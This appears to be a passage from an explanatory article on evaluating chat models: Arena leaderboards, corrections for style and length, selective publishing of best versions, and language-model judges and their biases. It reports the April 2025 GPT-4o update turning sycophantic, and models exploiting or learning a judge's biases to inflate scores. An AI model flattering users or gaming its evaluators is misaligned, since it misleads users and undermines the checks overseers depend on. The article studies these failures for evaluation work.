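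In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) object that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. An old model and a new one may never have been compared directly, so their relative scores depend on opponents they share. If visitors were asking harder questions by the time the new model was added, those shared opponents may not allow a fair comparison. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which makes the problem easier to study but doesn't supply the missing votes.

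A small release of code and data in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows what the result looks like. These are some of the scores from a basic Bradley-Terry fit to 140,000 conversations from 2025:

| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 |
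| DeepSeek R1, May version | 1,074 | 1,067 to 1,082 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point lead over o3 corresponds to winning about 56% of the time. Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. So o3 ties for second place with the March preview and Grok 4, although its score is 19 points below the preview's. DeepSeek R1 ranks third because the top of its interval, 1,081.8, is just below the bottom of the preview's, 1,082.0. A difference of one place on such a leaderboard can therefore mean very little.

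### Correcting for length and formatting

People may vote for a reply because it is longer or has neater headings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the Arena team tried to separate this effect from the rest of a model's score. It added terms for style to the log-odds that the model on the left wins:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left wins})}{P(\text{right wins})} = s_L - s_R + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

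The first two terms are the models' scores, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Each z is a difference in style between the two replies, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The scores and the γ values are estimated together.

To calculate z for length, LMSYS first divided the difference between the two replies' lengths by their sum. This gives 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens. Dividing by the sum makes sense because a reader would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in the longer pair. LMSYS then normalised the differences to compare the effects of length, headings, lists and bold text.

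The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally good but one reply is longer by one normalised unit, the longer reply wins about 56% of the time. The same difference in lists changes the win rate by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because replies with more lists are usually longer.

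Suppose model A beats model B 59% of the time, a lead of 63 Elo points, and A's replies are always longer by one normalised unit. Subtracting the length effect of 0.249 from A's log-odds of 0.364 leaves 0.115, which lowers the win rate to 53% and the lead to 20 points. The length effect can't be estimated from the votes between A and B alone, because A's replies are always longer. It has to be estimated from other battles and assumed to be the same here.

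The correction changed many models' places on the leaderboard:

| Model | Original rank | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

This is strong evidence that style correlates with votes, but it doesn't prove that style causes them. A reply that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more likely to be right. Correcting for length would then take away credit the model deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this and suggests randomised trials, in which researchers would change a reply's length or formatting and measure how the votes change.

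The corrected score estimates how the models would compare if their replies had the same length and formatting, but users receive the actual replies. A developer choosing a chatbot for customers might therefore prefer the uncorrected score, while a researcher who wants to know which model is more knowledgeable might prefer the corrected one. If the two scores rank the models differently, reading some of the replies is better than trusting either score.

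The effects of style may also depend on the setting. In August 2025, Arena returned to a standard Bradley-Terry fit for its search leaderboard after finding that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. In another analysis, Arena added emoji count and the emotional tone of replies to its style features.

Arena uses the same kind of correction for biases unrelated to style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles tended to favour the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias when it began counting these votes in May 2026.

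An earlier change to the site had revealed a similar problem. It let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that both received the winning reply as context. About 70% of votes in the 2025 data were the first in a conversation. In later votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often and Gemini models won less often, though LMArena found that Gemini models did better when the previous reply had also come from a Gemini model. An Arena score therefore partly measures how well a model continues another model's work, which someone using a single chatbot may never need.

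### When people prefer the worse reply

None of these corrections help if raters can't recognise the better answer. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. On tests of knowledge and ability, they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

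This fits Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. The crowd workers' votes still had value, because a clearer presentation can make a reply more useful. But a developer should also test a model on questions with known answers before claiming that it knows more.

It can also help to ask raters about specific faults. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors recorded whether each reply made up information, as well as which reply they preferred. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. Raters can check summaries well for made-up information because they have the source text. To check an answer about medieval tax law, most raters would need a search engine or an expert.

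OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later (FXStreet, 2025) because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account of the episode, OpenAI says that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

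Those users had taken part in an A/B test, in which some people receive the new version and others keep the old one. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's tests measured how long people used ChatGPT and how often they rated replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both measures can improve when a chatbot flatters people. A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and discover its flaws only after spending their savings.

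The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward in training. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of vote, so it was a poor check on the training. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

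Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over these impressions. That seems right in hindsight, but a large company will probably have a few uneasy testers before almost every release. It can't cancel all of those releases, so it needs a way to investigate vague complaints.

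OpenAI's evaluations for deciding on a release did not include a test for sycophancy. A simple test would give the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and measure how often the model agreed with both. If a tester felt vaguely uneasy about a model, such a test could give the company a result to compare with its A/B tests. It would detect only sycophancy, so testers' impressions would still be useful for finding new problems.

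### Submitting many versions and publishing the best

A leaderboard can mislead even if every vote is sound. Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and didn't require them to publish all the scores. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site shortly before the release of Llama 4. The highest score among many versions is probably partly due to luck, as it is in a vote on many checkpoints, so publishing only that score overstates how good the model is.

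The size of the error depends on the number of versions and votes. The table shows how far the highest score would exceed the true one, on average, if all the versions were equally good and played against evenly matched opponents with no ties.

| Votes per version | Best of 2 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 Elo points | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 13 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since the difference was only about 1.1 standard errors, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher score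 benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues describe the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, so LMArena's figure seems more credible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

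Versions of a model also differ in actual quality, so choosing the best one is partly legitimate. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The 38-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably wasn't all luck. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

The version of a model that does best on Chatbot Arena may not be the best elsewhere. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry, for example, was not the version it released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, the Arena team said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". New votes would not have solved this, because visitors might have continued to like the customised model. The solution is to test the version that people can use.

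Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. It still suggests that a developer with more Arena data can improve its Arena results without making the model much better in general.

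Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. Arena has adopted a weaker remedy. Its April 2026 policy still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

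New votes fully correct a score inflated by luck only if they replace the old ones. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000, the combined score will still be about 7 points too high. A score based only on the new votes would not include this error. The policy does not specify whether Arena discards the earlier votes.

### Asking experts to compare finished work

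A visitor to Chatbot Arena can judge a short explanation fairly quickly, but not a legal brief or a financial model. OpenAI's GDPval study therefore used judges from the relevant occupation, who didn't know which work came from a model. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, based the tasks on their own work. The strongest model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons.

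The experts still agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, slightly less than InstructGPT's contractors, although the tasks and scoring were different. Style also still mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as document and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Good layout is part of professional work, but a client who cares mostly about correct figures might choose a different model from the overall winner.

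Arena has tried to get some of these benefits without hiring experts. In November 2025, it introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that seem to require the most specialised knowledge and reasoning. It also added leaderboards for fields such as medicine and law. These show how models perform on harder questions, but the votes still come from whoever wrote the prompts. MedArena, by contrast, collects its preferences from clinicians.

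In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks partly by user behavior, such as downloading the resulting files, expressing disapproval or asking the model to try again. A download may be better evidence that someone found a file useful than a vote is, although people also download files to check their quality.

Measures of behaviour need correcting too. Agent Arena's original score for steerability, or how well a model responds to direction, counted only whether the model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would score zero, even though each left one mistake unfixed and the second needed far fewer corrections. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge, so that models also get credit for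 being right the first time.

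## Language models as judges in place of people

Comparing two checkpoints reliably can take hundreds of human votes, so many developers use another language model to choose between the replies. A model judge compares the replies themselves, so its verdicts are much closer to a human comparison than validation loss is. But these verdicts are still predictions of what people would choose, and their accuracy depends on the judge, the task and how similar the two models are.

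### From a set of prompts to a win rate

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and a baseline model. AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, has 805 prompts and uses versions of GPT-4 as both the baseline and the judge.
2. Generate a reply to each prompt with both models, using the decoding settings that users will get.
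3. Show the judge the prompt and both replies without the models' names. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked "Which response better serves the user's request?" and had the judge give a short justification before its verdict of A, B or tie.
4. Swap the two replies and ask again. A reply wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result is a tie. (AlpacaEval saves money by randomising the order instead.)
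5. Count each tie as half a win and divide by the number of prompts.

Suppose the judge picks model A in both orders on 50 of 100 prompts, picks model B in both orders on 30, and changes its choice on the other 20. A's win rate is (50 + 10)/100, or 60%.

Han and Kim spent about $157 on at least 50,000 judgements by five models, or roughly a third of a cent each.

A judge can also grade one reply at a time, as GPT-5.5 did in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. Grading 50 checkpoints this way takes 50 sets of grades, while comparing every pair would take 1,225 sets of comparisons. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that single grades can miss small differences and may shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

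### What a judge fixes and which biases it adds

A bad decoder lowers a model's win rate with a judge but leaves its validation loss unchanged. The system described earlier, which had a loss of only 1.01 but produced gibberish 99% of the time, would lose nearly every comparison. The judge also needs no reference reply, so writing "large" where a reference writer chose "big" should not count against a model.

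Rare failures are still easy to miss. If 1% of a model's replies are gibberish, it will give about eight gibberish replies to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which lowers its win rate by only about half a percentage point. The developer can, however, find them by reading the comparisons the model lost.

Judges also have biases, and one is that the order of the answers can change their verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24% of the time, because it usually chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the answers were very similar. On Chatbot Arena battles, Han and Kim's five newer judges were consistent 79% to 89% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favouring one model, but it turns inconsistent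 verdicts into ties, so a judge that always chose the first reply would give every model a win rate of 50%.

Judges may also prefer longer answers when the extra length adds no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to establish, because its own replies might be better. Researchers therefore compare judges' verdicts with people's. *Play Favorites (2025)* used expert ratings of nine models and found that judges tended to favour their own replies and those of related models. Han and Kim found a less uniform pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored Google's models 16 percentage points higher than human voters did, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points higher.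 But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's models 10 points lower than voters did, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 25 points.

A judge can also accept a wrong answer, even to a problem it can solve. In 20 judgements on maths questions, Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge accepted an incorrect answer 14 times. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and showed the judge that solution, the number fell to three. This method brings back a reference answer, but the judge uses it to check the response and doesn't require the same wording.

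### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues tried to remove the length bias from AlpacaEval by asking what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, the estimated probability that the judge prefers m's reply is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

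As before, σ converts log-odds into a probability. The θ terms represent the models' general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two replies, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other.

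The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average win probability when Δ is set to zero on every prompt. Suppose the regression gives a model a 60% chance of winning on one prompt, its reply is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.6. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46. A 60% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and subtracting the length term leaves −0.05, or a 49% chance of winning.

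The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible, then compared these replies with the model's ordinary ones. The uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the corrected one from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a very concise reply can leave out something useful.

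With a correction for reply length, the GPT-4 judge's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement isn't conclusive (p = 0.07). Arena voters also favour longer replies, so the increase suggests that the judge favoured them even more.

Open models trained on preferences, which often wrote long replies, lost the most. Their developers may have been exploiting the judge's bias, deliberately or not. The corrected score can be exploited too. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Dubois and colleagues also tried cutting GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. A simple version of the regression attributed the bad replies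 to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The published version limits the size of φ, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%.

### How often judges agree with people

For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their crowd workers. It agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time and with the researchers 79% of the time. Both figures are slightly below the crowd workers' 82% agreement with each other, but with only 50 examples, the differences could easily be due to chance.

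For MT-Bench, released the same year, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on replies from six models. The 58 voters were mostly graduate students. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the replies. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%.

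By the formula in the previous section, if people agree with each other 81% of the time, a judge could match them up to 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is below that limit, so it isn't a perfect judge.

The six models were also very unequal, ranging from GPT-4 to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had no chat training. GPT-4's agreement with people was almost 100% for the most unequal pairs of models but only about 70% for the most evenly matched.

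Newer judges have a harder job because leading models are now closer in quality. Han and Kim tested five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models from 2025. Agreement with voters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By a rough conversion, when the judges picked a winner, GPT-6 Luna matched the voter about 54% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 70%.

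Each battle had only one vote, so some of the disagreement probably comes from voters' mistakes or unusual tastes. The two larger Claude judges agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness, but Han and Kim didn't test this.

Agreement is much higher when the judge has specific facts to check. In *MKA (2026)*, an automatic grader checked professional work for things such as correct values and required fields. It agreed with experts on 96.2% of the criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader to compare complete work products in GDPval. It matched experts' preferences 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human comparisons.

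Some studies make a judge look better than it is by comparing it with a panel of people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts (2026)*, a judge matched the majority's choice between two arguments 72% of the time, while two individuals agreed only 56% of the time. But a majority is easier to match than an individual. An agreement rate of 56% means that a typical person could match the majority up to about 67% of the time. With only 50 pairs of arguments, the judge's 72% isn't clearly better. (In a fairer test that left out one person at a time, the judge did at least as well as that person 84% of the time.)

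The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to their code. GPT-4's agreement with the median of six human ratings was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The six people's agreement with one another was 0.69, so GPT-4 looked better than a person. But comparing each person with the median of the other five raised the human score to 0.78, above GPT-4's 0.75. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60 to 0.64 with the same instructions as GPT-4.

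### Matching people's rankings

A developer choosing a model usually cares more about whether the judge ranks the models correctly than about its individual verdicts. A judge can be wrong about many replies and still get the ranking right if its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose people prefer model A's reply on 60 of 100 prompts and model B's on the other 40. Two judges each disagree with them on 34 prompts:

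| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| People chose A, judge chose B | 17 | 34 |
| People chose B, judge chose A | 17 | 0 |
| Agreement with people | 66% | 66% |
| A's win rate according to the judge | 60% | 26% |

The first judge's mistakes favour each model equally, so A's win rate is exactly right. If its mistakes also cancelled out for every other pair of models, its ranking would have a correlation of 1 with people's ranking. The second judge agrees with people just as often but picks the wrong model overall, perhaps because B writes longer replies.

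The real judges in Han and Kim's study differed in a similar way. Haiku and Flash-Lite had modest kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, but their rankings of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the voters' ranking. Each put only two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Opus and Sonnet got six wrong, and GPT-6 Luna got 15. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance.

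Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *DSArena* that judges that agree with users at nearly the same rate can rank models differently. Users submitted data-analysis tasks and compared complete reports from two AI agents. On 500 of these comparisons, three judges agreed with the user 66% to 67% of the time, but their rankings of 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at only 0.46 to 0.64. The rankings are uncertain because there were so few comparisons per model.

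The judges and users also seemed to weigh figures and correctness differently. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, and the judges chose it 57% of the time. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, but users chose it in only 41%. The judges may have been right about many of these reports. If so, they would be poor predictors of user preference but useful for finding errors that users miss.

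Creative work seems especially difficult for language models to judge. *Creativity Benchmark (2025)*, which tested marketing ideas, found that correlations between the judges' rankings and people's were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models being ranked.

AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 is much more encouraging, but its leaderboard includes models with win rates from about 2% to 50%. A judge that ranks such different models well may still be unable to distinguish two neighbouring checkpoints.

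### A weak test of small judges

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026), Tiwari reported much worse results. Two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded 300 replies from 0 to 100. Their grades correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average grades from nine people. Yet when they graded the same reply three times, they gave the same score 97% and 92% of the time.

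This is good evidence that a repeatable judge can be inaccurate, but weak evidence about stronger judges. Both judges were small and had been out for about two years. On maths questions, the correlation between LLaMA's judgments and people's was close to zero, and LLaMA may have been unable to solve many of the problems.

The replies were also unusual because they came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and half of them were 77 characters or shorter. If most were bad, the judges had to make fine distinctions between poor answers, which would lower the correlations. A developer usually needs to know which of two competent replies is better, and a judge that is bad at giving exact grades out of 100 might still choose well between two replies.

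### When the judge also selected the training data

Developers often use a language model to filter their training data and then use the same judge, or at least the same criteria, to evaluate the model trained on that data. This happened with Zephyr and with O'Neill and colleagues' models.

The fine-tuned model can learn the judge's biases, such as one toward confident openings. As with the noisy reward scores described earlier, if the bias is unrelated to quality and varies as much as quality does, only half of the selected replies' advantage in score reflects better quality. If a model successfully imitates these replies, the same judge's scores will show twice its real improvement.

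Its validation loss doesn't provide an independent check if the held-out replies passed the same filter, because a model can lower its loss by learning the quirk. The loss and the judge's win rate may then both improve even if people don't notice any improvement.

A model can learn a style the judge rewards from very little data. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, which raised the grade it received from GPT-4, the judge, from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10. GPT-4 gave the same grade to a version trained on 77 times as much text, even though that version scored 47% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 37% for the first.

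Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps if its biases are different, but judges share many biases. According to Han and Kim, Arena's staff had 12 models judge battles from 2026. Even when all 12 chose the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of those voters were probably mistaken, but a developer can't assume that judges are right because they agree. Fresh human votes and questions with known answers are better checks.

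### Loss first, then a judge, then people

A developer with many checkpoints can use all three measures in turn. Within a sweep, they can use loss to rule out bad learning rates and batch sizes among runs with the same data and number of epochs. They shouldn't use it to choose the number of epochs, so they should keep the last checkpoint of each promising run even if an earlier one had a lower loss.

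A judge can then compare the remaining candidates. Testing five of them against a baseline on 805 prompts, in both orders, takes 8,050 judgements, which would cost about $25 at Han and Kim's average price. The standard error of each win rate is at most 1.8 percentage points, so the test should detect large differences but not differences of one or two points.

Some of the judge's biases matter less at this stage. If all the candidates come from the same base model and training data, a preference for one company's style should affect them about equally. Reply length can still differ between checkpoints, so the developer should report the average length and a length-controlled win rate.

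Developers have good reason to test judges against human votes before choosing one. About 150 votes on the developer's own kind of prompt would usually be enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time from one that agrees 54% of the time, and at $1.30 each they would cost about $200. Adding more judges is a poor substitute for choosing a good one. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges produced a worse ranking than either of the best two judges did alone. A reward model is another option. Arena says one trained on its votes predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5.

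People should make the final comparison. Arena has worked this way since July 2026, publishing automatic scores for new models on its leaderboards while it waits for human votes.

The developer can also use the final votes to check the judge. Suppose people compare replies from the best candidate and its predecessor on 785 prompts and pick the candidate's reply 55% of the time, while the judge picks it 64% of the time on the same pairs. If the judge and the people agree on 66% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the judge's nine-point error runs from about 5 to 13 points. The developer then knows that this judge exaggerates this kind of improvement.

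The judge could in principle reduce the number of human votes needed, because the developer can measure its error on a small sample and correct its verdicts on a much larger one. For two closely matched models and unlimited judge verdicts, the best correction of this kind saves a share of about

$$(2a-1)^2$$

of the human votes, where a is the rate at which the judge and people agree. With 85% agreement, as in MT-Bench, that is about half. With 66%, it is only 10%, and the developer would still need about 705 of the 785 votes.
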